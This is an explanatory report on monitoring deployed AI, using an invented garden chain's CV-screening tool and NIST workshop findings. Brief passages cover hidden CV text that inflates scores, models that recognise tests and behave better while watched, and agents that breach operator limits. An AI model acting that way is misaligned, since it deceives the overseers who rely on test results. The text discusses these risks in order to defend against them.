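Rao and colleagues arrived at six categories. The measures in the table are invented examples for the garden chain's CV tool.

| Kind | What it checks | Example of a measure | Trouble it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of high-scoring applicants who do well at interview, by sex | Ethical breach, if accuracy falls for one group |
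| Operational | Whether the service runs reliably | Hours per month in which the tool returns no scores | Sometimes an attack |
| Human factors | How people and the system work together | Share of rejected CVs that a recruiter opened | Innocent misuse; ethical breach |
| Security | Weakness to attacks and misuse | CVs whose hidden text raises the score by 10 points | Vulnerability; malicious misuse |
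| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and policies | Women's rate as a share of the men's | Ethical breach; use that breaks the supplier's terms |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people and society | Share of applicants over 50 whom every employer using the tool rejects | Ethical breach |

Vulnerabilities and malicious misuse belong mainly under security. A recruiter who rejects people without reading their CVs is misusing the tool without attacking it, so this fits better under human factors.

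The taxonomy has no separate category for ethical breaches. If the tool began to underrate women, an engineer might see a loss of accuracy for one group, while a lawyer might see a possible breach of the Equality Act. A researcher with records from fifty employers might see women losing interviews across a whole trade. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. This can become a problem when a company gives each category to a different department, because each may leave discrimination to the others. The garden chain is better off making one compliance manager responsible for comparing how the tool rates men and women, whichever category that falls under.

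Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the papers, while security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors. This is plausible, though the difference could also reflect who attended and which papers the team chose.

### Missing methods and baselines

Participants complained that they had no standards for monitoring and often didn't know what to measure. One asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools. ISO/IEC 42005 came out in the same month as the largest workshop, but its clause on monitoring is too short to fill this gap.

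A single monitoring method for every system may be impossible, because an employer needs to compare groups of applicants, while a hospital whose AI drafts medical notes needs to count wrong doses. One participant said that calculating metrics differently for each use made it hard to build a common monitoring platform. A standard could still require every organisation to record its measure, its threshold, its sample size and the person who responds. According to one of the reviewed papers, some methods may already exist under other names. The garden chain's 80% threshold, for instance, matches a rule of thumb that US regulators adopted for hiring tests in 1978.

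Participants also asked whether anyone had established baselines, the earlier results against which to judge new ones. Suppose the chain first compares men and women a year after buying the tool and finds that the women's rate is 75% of the men's. It can't tell whether the tool has got worse, or whether its recruiters did better before they had it. Amsterdam could compare its model with its caseworkers because it measured the bias of both.

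### Late outcomes and scattered records

To check whether a system is right, an organisation needs to know what happened afterwards, and that information often comes late or never. Suppose 80% of the people hired through the CV tool pass a six-month probation, and an update cuts this to 60%. With the same error risks as in the Amsterdam calculation, the chain needs about 80 hires under each version to detect the fall:

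n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.40) ÷ (0.80 − 0.60)² ≈ 80

At ten hires a month, the chain takes eight months to make enough hires and waits six more for the last to finish probation, by which time the update is 14 months old. Rejected applicants never supply an outcome. Interview results arrive sooner, but a recruiter who has seen the score may judge the applicant by it.

The records are also in different places. To explain one low score, an investigator may need the original CV from a jobs site, the instructions the software company sent to the language model, the model version used, and the recruiter's clicks. Participants said logging across such distributed systems was difficult. A shared reference number for each application would help, and it takes little work if the companies agree on it before the tool goes into use.

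Companies have legal reasons to keep some records private. Logs can contain personal data, and contracts with business customers may forbid sharing them. Sometimes employers don't know they have anything to monitor, because staff use chatbots on personal accounts.

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a later workshop, distinguishes the continuing exchange of safety knowledge from formal reports to an authority. The garden chain mostly needs the exchange, because it wants to hear about a new version of the language model before there is an incident to report.

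### Weak incentives and high costs

Participants described a "lack of incentives to report incidents" and customers who see no reason to pay extra for monitoring. A company that looks less hard for discrimination has less to report, as is true under the EU's reporting rules. It also spends less on repairs and lawyers, at least until someone else finds the problem. One participant asked how far anyone could trust a company's checks on its own compliance.

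Participants mentioned Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people have a reason, such as a reward, to improve their figures. For example, a recruiter might open each CV for one second to meet the monthly count. Participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, which means searching where data are easy to get, as the logistics company TVS SCS did with its usage figures.

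Monitoring also takes computing time and skilled staff, and participants found qualified people hard to hire. One described waiting months for permission to run a field study, even though it was exempt from the usual rules on research with people. A paper in the review predicts that developers of AI agents will accept a "monitorability tax" by using a slightly weaker or more expensive model because its behaviour is easier to check. Monitoring software can be cheap, as with Anthropic's Clio, but someone still has to investigate what it finds.

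### Models that may notice a test

Participants asked how to tell whether a model was trying to evade monitoring. NIST's web page announcing the study, *New Report*, calls methods for detecting deceptive behaviour "underexplored". A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it will look safer than it is in ordinary use.

An employer can reduce this risk without knowing a model's motives. The garden chain could copy real CVs, change the names and send the copies through the tool among ordinary applications. It could then compare the results with those from the software company's official test. A difference would show that the official test was a poor guide to daily use. It wouldn't prove deception, because the official test may use tidier CVs.

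Security tests have another limit, even for a model that behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, proved in 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Vassilev therefore recommends constantly searching for new attacks, making regular updates and planning for a quick recovery.

### What to do after an alarm

One participant found it unclear what the plan was after someone detected an anomaly. Others asked who was responsible for resolving incidents and who could act on a finding. These few remarks don't show how many organisations lack a plan. But the problem is easy to believe, since even Microsoft's security teams needed the people who discovered the EchoLeak flaw to explain it to them.

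The cause of an anomaly is seldom clear at first. A fall in the women's rate may be due to chance, a fault in the data or discrimination, and a different person would normally handle each. The plan therefore has to name someone to make decisions while the cause is unknown, and set out a safe course if no one finds an explanation. In the garden chain's plan, the safe course is to suspend the scores after 15 working days without an explanation.

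### How much companies disclose

The workshops produced no figures on how widely organisations monitor their AI. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) offers some indirect evidence. It scored 13 developers of general-purpose models on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

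The fall overstates the change, because the researchers added companies, replaced 55 of the questions, tightened others and left only nine the same. Still, just seven companies agreed to submit a report about themselves, down from 14 the year before, and the new questions can't fully explain that.

Companies disclosed less about how people use the models after release, and with what effects, than about most other subjects. Seven questions cover monitoring after release, including whether a company discloses misuse incidents and has a public process for reporting flaws. This group of questions is new, so there is no trend yet.

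Disclosure is also different from monitoring. A developer could monitor its models closely without publishing anything, or publish a policy that nobody follows. Piao and colleagues took a more practical measure, checking whether AI companies offered any way to report a flaw. Neither study gives the share of *deployers* that monitor their systems. US agencies' inventories under M-25-21 come closer, but the agencies fill them in themselves.

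The index also gives some evidence on whether automation could reduce the work these checks take. For six companies, Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search for the same information as their own team. On average, the agent found something the team had missed on 13 of the 100 questions and missed something the team had found on eight. It also returned irrelevant material that only an expert could recognise as such. An agent may therefore work well for a second check of a supplier's documents, as long as an expert reviews what it finds.

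### Why incident counts follow the news

Several public databases collect AI incidents, including the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the AI Incident Database and MIT's AI Incident Tracker. Each database has its own criteria, according to a paper that Rao and colleagues cite, and another paper notes that "AI incident" has no clear definition. Two databases can therefore report different totals for the same year even if neither contains errors.

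One workshop participant objected that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Coverage can change faster than the number of incidents. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents in one year and journalists report 2% of them, so a database built from news stories records 20. If there are only 800 the next year, but journalists report 5% because AI has become a bigger story, the database records 40, twice as many as before, even though the number of incidents has fallen by a fifth.

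The press is also more likely to cover certain kinds of harm. The Grok images involved a famous owner, and anyone could see them. If the garden chain's tool put forward too few women one month, each rejected applicant would know only that nobody had phoned her. A paper in the review raises the question of how a reporting system could capture harm that is spread over thousands of people and may be invisible in any single case. That would require comparing groups, as in Amsterdam.

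Even with a complete count, calculating a rate would require knowing how many times people had used the systems. The databases are more useful as a source of ideas. An employer can look up what has gone wrong with other hiring tools and check whether its own impact assessment covers those problems.

### What NIST has done since

At another NIST workshop, held in May 2026 on AI incidents, Raunak and Cihon proposed writing separate guidance for attacks on AI and for harm caused by its misuse or malfunction (*AI Incident Management*, 2026). The first would cover flaws like EchoLeak, and the second would cover misuse such as the espionage campaign that used Claude. The guidance on misuse and malfunction would focus on national security and public safety. Discrimination is not among the examples, so employers may have to wait longer for help with it.

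NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin sent in November, reports that more than 400 people took part. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, which US agencies now use as a term for AI.) It lists monitoring, collecting evidence and sharing incident information as areas for future work. NIST also wants to clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users, which participants had asked about in 2025.

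*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, gives the most concrete advice so far. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents, though they may also apply to deployers. The agencies recommend setting severity scores in advance, deciding how to respond to particular scenarios, building a way to stop an agent quickly, and learning from near misses as well as incidents.

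The document concerns agents that take significant actions nobody instructed them to take and that breach their operator's limits. A CV tool that marks women down while scoring CVs as instructed would not fit that description. The garden chain could still follow the advice to hold drills, for example by sending the compliance manager a set of invented bad monthly figures without warning while the head of recruitment is on holiday, and timing how long someone takes to decide whether to suspend the scores.
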